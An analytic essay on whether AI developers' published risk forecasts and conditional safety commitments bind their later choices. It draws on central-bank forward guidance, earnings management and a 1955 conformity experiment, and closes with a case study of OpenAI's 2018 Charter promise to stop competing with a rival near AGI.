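# Whether Published AI Risk Forecasts Constrain the Forecaster's Later Choices

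## How a forecast can bind the person who makes it

AI risk forecasts are dated public statements about what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. AI companies, individual executives, researchers and governments all publish them. Many are a single number, known in the field as p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

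Some of the higher risk estimates come from people who build the technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), and his company went on building. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has put the figure as high as 20%. After releasing Grok 4, he remarked that even if the outcome was bad he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Giving such an estimate doesn't by itself oblige the forecaster to do anything, so continuing to build doesn't necessarily contradict it. To people outside the industry, though, it can look like a contradiction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling a passenger before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

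### Forecasts, targets and commitments

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "a model that can do a scientist's job will probably exist by 2030", and it can turn out right or wrong. A target is a result the issuer is trying to achieve, such as "we aim to build such a model by 2030". A commitment is a public statement that the issuer will act in a stated way, such as "we will not release such a model without outside testing". A company that misses a target has failed at something, but it hasn't broken a promise as it would by violating a commitment. In practice the categories overlap, because a company's forecast about its own products is usually also its plan.

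Economists who study central banks have names for the same difference. In *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2012) looked at what the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, tells the public about the future. "Delphic" guidance, named after the Greek oracle, only forecasts the economy and the committee's likely response. "Odyssean" guidance, named after the hero who had himself tied to the mast, publicly commits the committee to a future action, such as holding rates at zero for longer than conditions would otherwise warrant. A commitment constrains its issuer only if the issuer will later prefer to do something else.

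AI developers have mostly published conditional commitments, which are promises to act if a stated condition (the trigger) is met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, called them "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model until they are ready. In his example, the trigger is a model that could coach a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise, given perhaps $50,000 and six months, to a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that help from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't do both, it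 should not deploy the model or even keep it.

People can accept this text without agreeing on when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will. Someone who expects it next year can sign, and so can a sceptic who thinks the promise will require little beyond running some tests. Karnofsky counts that as a strength. It also means that a company can bind itself without forecasting anything, and that even a forecast of disaster need not bind the company that makes it.

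### What a probability implies

Meteorologists have a standard way of getting from a probability to an action. Let L be the loss if a bad event strikes someone unprepared, C the cost of protection, and p the probability of the event. The average loss from doing nothing is p × L, while protection costs C whatever happens. So protection is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, which is the same as p being greater than C/L.

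Two people can accept the same forecast and rightly make different choices because they have different amounts to lose. To take invented figures, suppose two fruit growers hear that there is a 10% chance of frost, and heating an orchard for the night would cost either of them $5,000. One has blossom worth $200,000, so her expected loss is 0.1 × $200,000 = $20,000 and she lights her heaters. Her neighbour's crop is worth $30,000, so his expected loss is $3,000 and he leaves his heaters off.

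With AI there is a further complication, because one company's stopping may not prevent a catastrophe. If stopping only lowers the probability of catastrophe from p to q, its benefit is (p − q) × L, where L is the loss from a catastrophe. An executive who thinks rivals would build the same system a few months later may believe that p is 0.1 and q is 0.099, which makes the benefit of stopping a hundredth of what it would be if stopping removed the danger altogether. The executive may also place a high value on the benefits of AI and count their delay as part of C, the cost of stopping. And the company bears C itself, while nearly all of L falls on other people, so a calculation that is correct for the company's shareholders can be badly wrong for everyone else.

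None of this shows that the executives who keep building are right. If L is the death of everyone, p × L exceeds almost any cost, and the argument depends entirely on q. But a listener who hears p without L, C and q can't tell whether the speaker's actions fit the speaker's beliefs. Hardly any action is therefore inconsistent with a p(doom) stated on its own.

Average loss may also be the wrong thing to minimise. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considered a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and costs ten times as much as protection. Over thirty days, never protecting costs 1 unit on average and always protecting costs 3, so without a forecast it's cheaper to take the risk. With a moderately skilful forecast, someone who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8% of harmless days, while someone who mainly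 wants to avoid an unusually bad month should accept them on about 23%. Two people with the same p, L and C can therefore make different choices if one fears the worst case more. Stephenson's analysis also assumes repeated losses, but human extinction can happen only once, so its losses can't be averaged over many months.

### When publication changes a choice

Whether the issuer's conduct fits the forecast is one matter. Whether publishing the forecast altered that conduct is another, and a simple inequality captures it. Let g be what the issuer would gain by acting against the forecast, leaving aside any consequences of having published it. Let k be the extra cost that publication adds to acting that way. Publication changes the choice only if

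k > g > 0.

A published forecast binds its issuer only when g, the issuer's gain from acting against the forecast, is positive but smaller than k, the issuer's loss from contradicting it publicly. In that case, the issuer makes a different choice than it would have made had the forecast stayed private. If g is zero or negative, the issuer had no wish to act against the forecast anyway. If g is larger than k, the issuer acts against the forecast and accepts the loss.

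In a hypothetical example with invented figures, three companies each forecast that their next model will help people make weapons unless the company first spends six months on safeguards. A company acts against its forecast if it releases the model without spending those six months.

| Company | g | k | Choice if it had not published | Choice after publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$10 million | $60 million | waits | waits |
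| B | $40 million | $60 million | releases | waits |
| C | $90 million | $60 million | releases | releases |

Company A would wait even if it had published nothing, because it expects an accident to cost it more than the delay. Company B waits because it published. The two look identical from outside, since each issued a warning and then acted in keeping with it. In A's case, the belief that the model is dangerous was a common cause of both the warning and the delay, so consistent behaviour alone doesn't show whether a forecast influenced the forecaster. Breaking with a forecast doesn't show that it had no influence, either. Publication made it $60 million more expensive for Company C to break with its forecast, but C did so anyway. B would do the same if a rival's launch pushed B's gain from doing so above $60 million.

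Scholars of international law have debated this problem for decades. States mostly keep the treaties they sign, but von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether they comply because the treaty compels them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. She studied an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting current-account payments and concluded that compliance was largely due to those conditions. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed both her statistics and her framing. A treaty can attract governments that already mean to comply and still hold them to it later, when unforeseen circumstances tempt them to renege. In the terms used here, g may be negative on the day of signing and positive three years later. The same could easily be true of an AI company that publishes a cautious forecast while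 it is ahead of its rivals and then falls behind.

Simmons and Hopkins add that governments may start complying before they sign a treaty, to be sure they can. A company might likewise fix its security before publishing a forecast that would otherwise embarrass it. The fix would be an effect of publication, but a simple comparison of the company's conduct before and after the publication date would miss it. Researchers need statistical methods to tell such effects apart from cases where a common cause explains both the forecast and the conduct. They have applied these methods with some success to central banks and company accounts.

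### Where the cost comes from

Publishing a forecast doesn't by itself create a penalty for later acting against it. Marco Bassetto made the point formally in *Forward Guidance* (2019), a working paper that treats a central bank and the public as players in a game. If the bank knows nothing that households don't, the same outcomes are possible whatever it announces. If the bank has private information, its announcements can be useful as forecasts because they pass that information on, but they give the bank no extra power to commit itself, so any penalty for inconsistency has to come from something outside the announcement.

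A forecast binds its maker most directly when a written policy ties an action to it. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its risk policy of December 2023, committed the company to hardening its security if its models reach "or are forecasted to reach" a high level of risk. Under that wording, an internal forecast was enough to start expensive work, which also gave OpenAI a reason to avoid making the forecast. Any trigger that the issuer judges for itself creates the same incentive not to report a risk.

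Other people's plans can also bind a forecaster. *The value of a promise* (1992), an article in the journal *Law and Philosophy*, describes two traditional accounts of why promises bind, which are that they create expectations it would be wrong to disappoint and that they lead others to act in reliance on them. Forecasts do some of both, even though the forecaster has promised nothing. Inside a company, this reliance can take the form of hiring. Anthropic reported that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready when its models reached the next level in its risk policy. Once those people are hired, with budgets and deadlines built around the expected date, a manager who wants to skip the safeguards has to overrule them, and some may resign or talk to the press.

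The effect on reputation is harder to judge. Simmons and Hopkins argue that a government stakes more of its reputation on a treaty than on a general declaration of policy, and a stated probability is vaguer than either. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the post had drawn over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Many people treated Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or a marketing ploy. That reaction certainly did harm, but much of the harm came from stating the number publicly. A company can avoid that harm by keeping quiet and building exactly as before, so it doesn't belong in k. Coxon's resignation comes closer to belonging there, since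 he objected to what the companies were doing.

Law can make k larger and steadier, for instance by penalising a developer that departs from its published safety policy. Contracts can do the same on a smaller scale if a customer or lender writes the condition into the agreement. Investors can sue over a misleading statement of risk, which makes it more expensive to say one thing and do another, but they also want revenue, which raises g. Both pressures were probably strong when the argument over Hubinger's number broke out, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

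Karnofsky himself doubts that voluntary pledges can keep companies from large commercial opportunities for long, and expects the scheme to need outside auditors and eventually regulation. In the terms above, he expects g to outgrow any k a company sets for itself.

### Ways out, and warnings that defeat themselves

A forecaster who regrets a forecast can escape it without openly defying it. They can revise it, and outsiders often can't tell whether the revision is an honest response to new evidence. They can redefine its terms, which is easy with a word like "doom" because people already use it differently. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. They can also leave the forecast standing and withdraw the commitment attached to it.

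These exits limit k. If open defiance would cost Company B $60 million but a quiet revision would cost $5 million, then k is effectively $5 million, and B's gain of $40 million is ample reason to revise. Some commitments are written with an escape clause that lets the developer carry on if less careful rivals are about to overtake it. Such a clause can still be hard to use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a version, quoted by Karnofsky, that would require the developer to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

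A forecast can also fail because people believed it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a post on the blog Unfolding Atlas, gives the example of climate scientists whose dire projections don't come true because they prompt governments to cut emissions. A reader of the post objected that there is usually still a forecast that would be accurate after people respond to it. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if the forecaster announces no risk, and falls by 0.6 points for every point of risk announced (invented figures again). Announcing 40% brings the real chance down to 16%, while announcing 25% brings it down to exactly 25%, which makes the forecast accurate. The objection is correct as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the response, but it leaves the forecaster with an awkward choice, because the accurate forecast is less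 alarming and prompts less prevention than a higher one would.

When a forecaster also builds the AI, preventing the predicted harm depends partly on what the forecaster does later. If a warning did bind the forecaster, it would tend to look exaggerated afterwards, because the forecaster would have taken the precautions that kept it from coming true.

Conditional forecasts don't have to change when people hear them and act, because they give a separate probability for each response. For example, a developer might put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if nobody does anything and 10% if developers adopt a particular safeguard. Publishing both figures shows how much the developer thinks the safeguard would reduce the risk, which a single p(doom) leaves out, so outsiders can compare its conduct with its stated beliefs. They can't fully check the forecast, because only one of the two conditions will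 come about.

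## Measuring the effect in central banking and company accounts

The central banks of New Zealand and Norway publish forecasts of the interest rates they will set. New Zealand began in 1997 and Norway in 2005. Anyone can later compare each forecast with the rate the bank chose. An AI company that forecasts when its next model will become dangerous is in a similar position, because what it predicts depends partly on its own choices. But the banks make forecasts and decisions several times a year, and both are in the same unit, so economists can estimate how much an old forecast influences a new decision.

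### Interest rates in New Zealand and Norway

Mirkov and Natvik (2013), in *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts*, made that estimate and believed they were the first to do so. They start from a central bank that dislikes setting the wrong rate for the economy, dislikes changing the rate abruptly, and may also dislike departing from its own forecast. In the simplest version of their model, the bank chooses its rate i to make this sum as small as possible:

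½ [(i − i*)² + φ(i − i₋₁)² + κ(i − f)²]

Here i* is the rate that the state of the economy calls for, i₋₁ is last quarter's rate, and f is the forecast for this quarter that the bank published last quarter. The weight φ (phi) measures how much the bank dislikes abrupt changes, a preference that economists call interest-rate smoothing. The weight κ (kappa) measures how much it dislikes contradicting its forecast. Setting the derivative to zero gives the policy rule:

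i = (i* + φi₋₁ + κf) / (1 + φ + κ)

The bank's rate is a weighted average of the rate the economy needs, the old rate and the old forecast. If κ is zero, the forecast has no effect. κ corresponds to k in the condition k > g > 0, except that the penalty now grows with the size of the departure from the forecast. A bank with a positive κ therefore moves its rate part of the way towards its forecast, whereas the companies in the earlier example either kept to their forecasts or ignored them.

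Smoothing, or keeping the rate close to its previous level, is the main behavior that could be mistaken for adherence to a forecast. Suppose a bank's rate is 3%, it forecasts 3.1% for next quarter, and it then sets 3.1%. It may have felt bound by the forecast, or it may have wanted to stay close to 3%. Mirkov and Natvik therefore remove the part of each forecast that last quarter's rate would have predicted and put only the remainder into the rule. When they put in the whole forecast, it overlapped so heavily with last quarter's rate that last quarter's rate no longer seemed to matter. For New Zealand, they also had to hold φ at the value they had estimated without forecasts, because the estimation otherwise didn't converge.

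They had 51 quarters of data from New Zealand (1999 to 2011) and 25 from Norway (2005 to 2011). Nobody observes i*, so they tried three formulas for it. The first followed each bank's own documentation. The second was a standard Taylor rule, which sets the rate according to expected inflation and the output gap (how far the economy is running above or below its capacity). The third added the rate the bank expected to set next. The last column below is κ divided by the sum of all the weights in the rule. It shows how many percentage points the interest rate rose for each point by which the forecast exceeded the prediction based on last quarter's rate.

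| Bank | Formula for i* | κ | t-statistic | Pull of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | bank's own | 1.55 | 2.96 | 0.32 |
| New Zealand | Taylor rule | 2.51 | 1.74 | 0.29 |
| New Zealand | forward-looking | 1.15 | 2.61 | 0.23 |
| Norway | bank's own | 0.92 | 3.27 | 0.34 |
| Norway | Taylor rule | 0.80 | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| Norway | forward-looking | 0.52 | 2.08 | 0.22 |

The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and economists usually want it to be at least about 2 before they rule out chance. Mirkov and Natvik treat all six estimates as significant, though the t-statistics for the two from the Taylor rule are a little below 2. Adding the forecast also made the Taylor rule fit better, reducing its typical error from 30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 20 in New Zealand and from 21 to 12 in Norway.

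Norway's decision for the third quarter of 2008 shows how the rule works. In June the bank had forecast a rate of 5.75%. Without the forecast, the Taylor rule gives 5.5%, a figure that already allows for smoothing and so carries the combined weight 1 + φ. With the Norwegian estimates, φ = 1.303 and κ = 0.799, the calculation is

(2.303 × 5.5 + 0.799 × 5.75) / 3.102 = 5.56.

The bank set the rate at 5.75%, as it had forecast. Mirkov and Natvik present this quarter's decision as one that the forecast helps to explain. By this calculation, which is rougher than theirs because it uses the whole forecast, the forecast's influence accounts for only about 6 of the 25 basis points. The rest must come from something the rule leaves out. Someone who saw only that the bank had done what it forecast would have attributed the entire gap to the forecast.

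The pull also fades quickly. Forecasts from two or more quarters back made no clear difference, except in one of the Norwegian formulas. Mirkov and Natvik detected a reluctance to change course within about three months, but many AI forecasts concern events years away.

### Was it really the forecast?

A bank might match its forecast simply because it is good at predicting its own decisions. To check, Mirkov and Natvik replaced the formulas with each bank's "nowcast", its published estimate of the rate for the quarter already under way. A nowcast uses newer information, so an old forecast that was merely a good prediction should add nothing to it. They report that their finding held, which seems to overstate the results. For New Zealand, the whole forecast had a weight of −0.063, which would mean that the bank moved slightly away from what it had announced. The part of the forecast that last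 quarter's rate didn't predict had a weight of +0.108. For Norway, both weights were positive, but neither was clearly different from zero. However, the check may be too strict, because a bank that intends to follow its forecast would take that intention into account in its nowcast.

They also looked at Norway from 1999 to 2004, before it published rate forecasts. In place of the missing forecast, they used the market's three-month forward rate, a measure of what investors expected. Its weight was 0.395 with a t-statistic of about 1, and they concluded that the bank had not been following market expectations all along. But the standard error is about 0.4, so the true weight could easily have been 0.8, the weight Norges Bank later gave its own forecasts under the same Taylor rule. The sample of 23 quarters is too small to distinguish a bank that publishes forecasts from one that doesn't.

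The method doesn't seem prone to false positives. Mirkov and Natvik ran it on 3,000 sets of artificial data from a model economy in which they set the weight the bank gave to forecast errors. It found no adherence to forecasts when that weight was zero, and began to find some only when the weight reached a fifth of that given to inflation. In the journal version, Mirkov and Natvik (2016) describe the result more cautiously, writing that past forecasts have "explanatory power for current policy decisions" beyond the usual economic variables. The abstract no longer calls the banks constrained.

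Later work on the same banks provides only indirect evidence on this question. Frenkel, Jung and Rülke (2021), in *Testing for the rationality of central bank interest rate forecasts*, studied five central banks, including these two. The banks behaved as though forecasting a longer-term rate too high was twice as bad as forecasting it too low by the same amount. A bank with that preference has a reason to publish a lower forecast than it expects, protecting itself by adjusting the forecast rather than its later decision. Vamraak and Thorsrud (2025), in *Norges Bank Watch 2025*, report that foreign economic indicators partly predict how Norges Bank will revise its published path, and infer that the bank responds late to shocks from abroad. This delay could come from reluctance to depart from old forecasts or from slowness to take in foreign news.

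Together, these findings are decent evidence that publishing a forecast slightly shifts a central bank's next decision, but they are some way from proof. Central banking is also about the most favourable setting for finding such an effect.

### Predictions that look like promises

None of these estimates shows whether a bank meant its forecast as a promise. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) examines the same ambiguity in the Federal Reserve's statements. In January 2012 the Federal Open Market Committee said it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until "late 2014". This could be read as Delphic guidance, a forecast that left the committee free to raise rates early if the economy recovered early, or as Odyssean guidance, a promise to keep rates low even then.

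As long as the economy stays weak, both readings lead to the same low rates. They lead to different rates only if the recovery comes earlier than expected, and by then a committee that made a promise has good reason to regret it. The promise was useful because it encouraged people to spend during the slump. Once the slump is over, keeping the promise risks inflation, and the committee's only reason to keep it is to protect its reputation.

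Campbell and colleagues looked for evidence of promises in how private forecasters reacted to the committee's statements between 1994 and 2007. If investors take a statement as a promise of higher rates, forecasters should expect more unemployment and less inflation. Instead, when a statement raised expected interest rates, forecasters predicted lower unemployment and higher inflation, apparently because they thought the committee knew something encouraging about the economy. In a follow-up, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) attributed those reactions entirely to Delphic guidance. Much of the movement in interest-rate futures on announcement days remained unexplained, so the committee may also have conveyed some Odyssean promises.

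Consistent behaviour does not settle the matter either. From 1996 to 2007, expectations of the committee's rate a year ahead stayed close to a simple rule, differing from it with a standard deviation of 9 basis points. Campbell and colleagues point out that a committee committed to the rule would have produced the same data.

Charles Evans, one of the paper's authors, had proposed making the promise explicit. The committee would pledge to start raising rates from zero once unemployment fell below 7% or expected medium-term inflation rose above 3%. In AI policy, this would be called a conditional commitment with two numerical triggers. The unemployment rate is public, and the committee doesn't compile it. AI developers mostly measure their own triggers, which could give them another way to meet a forecast.

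### Meeting a forecast on paper

Company managers forecast profits and have some say in how their accountants count them. *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management* (Kasznik, 1999) found that managers who had forecast too much profit adjusted their reported earnings towards the forecast.

Managers can meet a profit forecast by adjusting the estimates that profit depends on, such as the value of bills that customers will never pay. Suppose a company has forecast a profit of $100 million and is heading for $96 million (invented figures). If its managers lower their estimate of unpaid bills by $4 million, the company reports $100 million and meets its forecast. If the bills do go unpaid, the loss will appear in a later year. The forecast has changed the company's report but not how it runs its business.

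Some managers change how they run the business. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. They said they would rather take real economic decisions with bad long-term consequences, such as putting off a worthwhile project, than adjust the accounts in ways that accounting rules allow. This is hard to reconcile with Kasznik's finding. Executives may have changed their habits after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, or they may be more willing to admit to postponing a project than to choosing a convenient accounting estimate. Smoothing earnings is also broader than meeting one's own forecast, since the expectations that executives worry about often come from outside analysts.

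The same executives said they try not to set disclosure precedents that would be hard to maintain. If AI companies are as selective, they will mostly publish forecasts they expect to stick to anyway, much as von Stein concluded about states and treaties.

AI developers have at least as much freedom in how they measure as accountants do. They often choose the test, the testing conditions and the pass mark. OpenAI, for instance, set itself the target of building an automated "research intern" and would also judge whether it had built one. A developer that has forecast a dangerous capability can avoid the burdensome consequences by concluding that its model falls just short. An outside observer therefore needs to know who did the measuring and whether the definition changed after the forecast.

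### Writing a judgment down

Banks and companies choose whether to publish, so those that publish may already differ from those that don't. An experiment can avoid this problem. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) reported one with 101 students at New York University, adapted from a well-known experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Each student had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but on most rounds the other participants, who were secretly working for the experimenters, all gave the same wrong answer.

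Deutsch and Gerard counted how often each student agreed with the group's wrong answer over two series of 18 judgments. Some students just announced their answers. Others wrote down their own judgment before hearing anyone else's. Some of these students left the sheet unsigned, kept it, and threw it away afterwards, while others signed it, knowing it would go to the experimenter.

| Condition | Face to face | Behind partitions |
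|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing down | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Signed and handed in the sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing a judgment down and signing it cut the errors by about two-thirds in the face-to-face sessions and by three-quarters when students sat behind partitions. The experimenters assigned each student to a condition, so differences in students' confidence are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

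The unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one, however. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that this was because students treated both as public. In another version, students wrote each answer on an erasable pad and then wiped it, so nobody else could see it. This also reduced errors, but significantly less than a signed sheet did. So people stick to a judgment partly because they have written it down and partly because others may see it. An AI company's private forecast could therefore constrain its staff to some extent, and publishing it would add only the effect of others seeing it.

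The students in the experiment were defending a correct answer against social pressure with no money at stake, whereas a company under commercial pressure may have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Later replications have mostly tested Asch's original finding about the pressure to conform. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an online atlas of replications, lists two successful ones, in which people gave the group's wrong answer on 33% and 35.4% of the relevant rounds. Mori and Arai ran Asch's experiment without actors and reported, in a comment on the Association for Psychological Science's *Asch Lives On* (2011), that women conformed and men did not. The evidence here for the protective effect of writing a judgment down, which is the part that matters for forecasters, still comes only from the 1955 experiment.

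### Tests for AI cases

These studies suggest five questions to ask about an AI developer or a government that has published a forecast:

1. Did the issuer publish a dated forecast before it made the choice? If the choice came first, the forecast may only describe a decision already taken.
2. Did the choice cost the issuer something, such as revenue, time or a lead over rivals? If not, g was not positive.
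3. What did similar issuers do without publishing a forecast? Rivals with comparable models can serve, and so can forecasts that the same company kept private.
4. Do insiders say that the forecast affected the choice? Emails and minutes from the time are worth more than interviews afterwards.
5. Could a common cause, such as a worrying test result, explain both the forecast and the choice?

A simple calculation can help answer the third question. Suppose a company normally tests a model for two months before release, then publishes a warning about its next model and tests that one for five. Over the same period, a rival with a similar model and no published warning goes from two months to four. The first company added three months and the rival added two, so the warning can plausibly explain at most one month of the increase. Even that assumes that the two companies would otherwise have added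 the same amount of testing. If the first company had also found a serious flaw in its model, the fifth question would apply, and the extra month might have nothing to do with the warning.

Insiders can sometimes answer questions that the comparisons can't settle, though they have reasons to flatter or attack their employer. A co-author of the 2012 paper on the Federal Reserve regularly attended the committee's meetings. In a footnote, he and his colleagues admit that it would be tempting just to ask him what "late 2014" meant, but they used only public information. With AI companies, asking insiders is often the best method available, because there is so little to count.

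A central bank makes the same kind of decision several times a year, measured in percentage points, while a leading AI developer releases only a handful of major models, each with different capabilities and often under a revised policy. The Norwegian Taylor rule with its forecast term has five coefficients, so if it were fitted to five decisions, it could match them all almost perfectly whatever had caused them. AI companies also have no accepted equivalent of the Taylor rule for estimating i*, the choice that the issuer would have made without a forecast. Economists disagree about which version of the rule to use, but nobody has any equation for when a company would have released a model if it had never warned about it. Pooling several companies would supply more decisions, but it would mean treating one company's delayed release and another's extra security spending as the same kind of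 event.

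## OpenAI's promise to stop competing if a rival was close to AGI

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, made a promise that depended on a forecast. It published a Charter on how it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

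OpenAI had little to lose by making this promise in 2018. By the spring of 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, and if it had stopped competing to make way for a rival, it would have given up much of that value. In the terms used earlier, g had become enormous. If OpenAI itself made the forecast that triggered the promise, it would also have a strong incentive not to conclude that a rival was close.

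### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI didn't say who would judge whether a rival was close to AGI. It could be the board, the chief executive or an outside panel, and these might give very different probabilities. OpenAI also didn't say whether the decision would rest on its own forecast, the rival's forecast or the average of independent experts' forecasts.

The promise also didn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and competitors would struggle to agree on what either means. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) argues that the chief executives of the leading AI companies distrust one another and that each thinks he is the one who can be trusted with AI. If that's right, none of them will readily decide that a competitor deserves his help.

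The words "before we do" are also ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 70% (invented figures). The rival passes the two-year test, but OpenAI still expects to finish first. The promise could require OpenAI to stop because the rival is close, or allow it to continue because the rival probably won't get there first. Under the second reading, two evenly matched companies could both continue, which is the race the promise was meant to prevent.

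Even a forecast that clearly passed the test might not oblige OpenAI to act, because the two-year figure is only an example of what a "typical" trigger "might" be. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers. The specifics also depended on agreements with the rival, so the rival would have to accept the help.

### Altman's dates

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* warned that progress "could hit a wall". By January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, was much more definite. He wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and told an interviewer that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term". Both remarks appear in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure.

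Only the second remark has a date. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Altman was giving AGI a better-than-even chance within four years, whereas the example in the Charter is a better-than-even chance within two. To convert one into the other, assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year that begins without it. If "probably" meant 50%, the chance within the first two years was

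1 − √(1 − 0.5) = 0.29, or 29%.

For the two-year chance to reach 50%, Altman would have needed to put the four-year chance at 75%. Someone who expected progress to speed up would put more of the probability in the later years, so they would need a four-year chance above 75%.

His forecast was also about AGI built by anyone, including OpenAI. Suppose he had thought there was a 60% chance of AGI within two years, and that OpenAI was as likely to be first as all its rivals combined. The chance of a rival building it first would then be 30%, split among several companies. A chief executive can therefore expect AGI very soon without believing that any particular rival is close to building it first.

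In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. A promise that depends on AGI becomes harder to apply when the company that made it no longer finds the term useful.

### Had the condition been met by March 2026?

In March 2026 an argument circulated that OpenAI's Charter now required it to stop competing. The argument held only if AGI was close, a rival was likely to build it first, and OpenAI would regard that rival as value-aligned and safety-conscious.

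The first premise was plausible. Altman may still have thought that AGI would probably arrive before January 2029, which was 34 months away. Under the same assumption as before, if he put the chance of AGI within those 34 months above about 63%, the chance within two years would exceed 50%. "Probably" can easily mean more than 63%, but he hadn't given a percentage, so his words alone don't show that the test was met.

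Evidence for the second premise was weaker. Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI on benchmarks in December 2025, and OpenAI reportedly declared an internal "code red", as Tech Trenches recounts. But a lead on some tests of released models doesn't show that Google had a better-than-even chance of building, within two years, a system that could do most economically valuable work. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had topped similar benchmarks. If a benchmark lead were enough to trigger the promise, OpenAI would have had to begin dismantling its business over a nine-month deficit. Companies also keep their most advanced models private at first, so OpenAI couldn't have known exactly how far ahead or behind it was.

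Anthropic was the natural candidate for the third premise, since former OpenAI researchers founded it with safety as its stated purpose. But in February 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn its own commitment to pause, and OpenAI had never said that Anthropic qualified. Google led on benchmarks in December, but that is not evidence that it was safety-conscious. The argument holds only if one company satisfies both premises.

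The argument shows how hard the promise would be to invoke, because every premise depends on a judgment that OpenAI had not assigned anyone to make. It doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the promise.

### A promise left on the website

The promise to stop competing and start assisting remained in the Charter after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, although the restructuring was an obvious opportunity to drop it. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI became a non-profit foundation and a for-profit company, with the foundation owning about a quarter of the company's stock, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* describes. OpenAI's mission statement in a tax filing released the following month no longer included the word "safely".

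Six months later, Altman (2026) published five new principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes the promise, and Altman didn't mention the Charter. In the closest passage, he expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI can collaborate in that way and still compete. The passage also gives no probability or date, so nobody could cite a forecast to show that such a period had begun.

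The press took this as a withdrawal, though OpenAI has neither repudiated nor reaffirmed the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with the promise unchanged. OpenAI had also said in the Charter that it would follow the document "throughout" the development of AGI, so the promise has no obvious end date. However, OpenAI (2026) gave the five principles as its guide when it set out its public policy agenda that June.

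Altman gave general reasons for the new principles. He wrote that the future is unpredictable, so OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns more, and that the company is "a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago". He said its earlier worry about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, had been misplaced. None of these reasons explains why a promise to help a safer rival should lapse. Altman also pledged to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". By that standard, OpenAI should announce and explain the change if it no longer considers itself bound by the promise.

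A later post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggests a possible reason for abandoning the promise. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. In 2018, OpenAI had treated competition late in AGI development as the danger. Someone who sees competition as a safeguard could reasonably object to one leading developer joining another instead of competing with it. But Altman and Brockman didn't say this was why OpenAI abandoned the promise.

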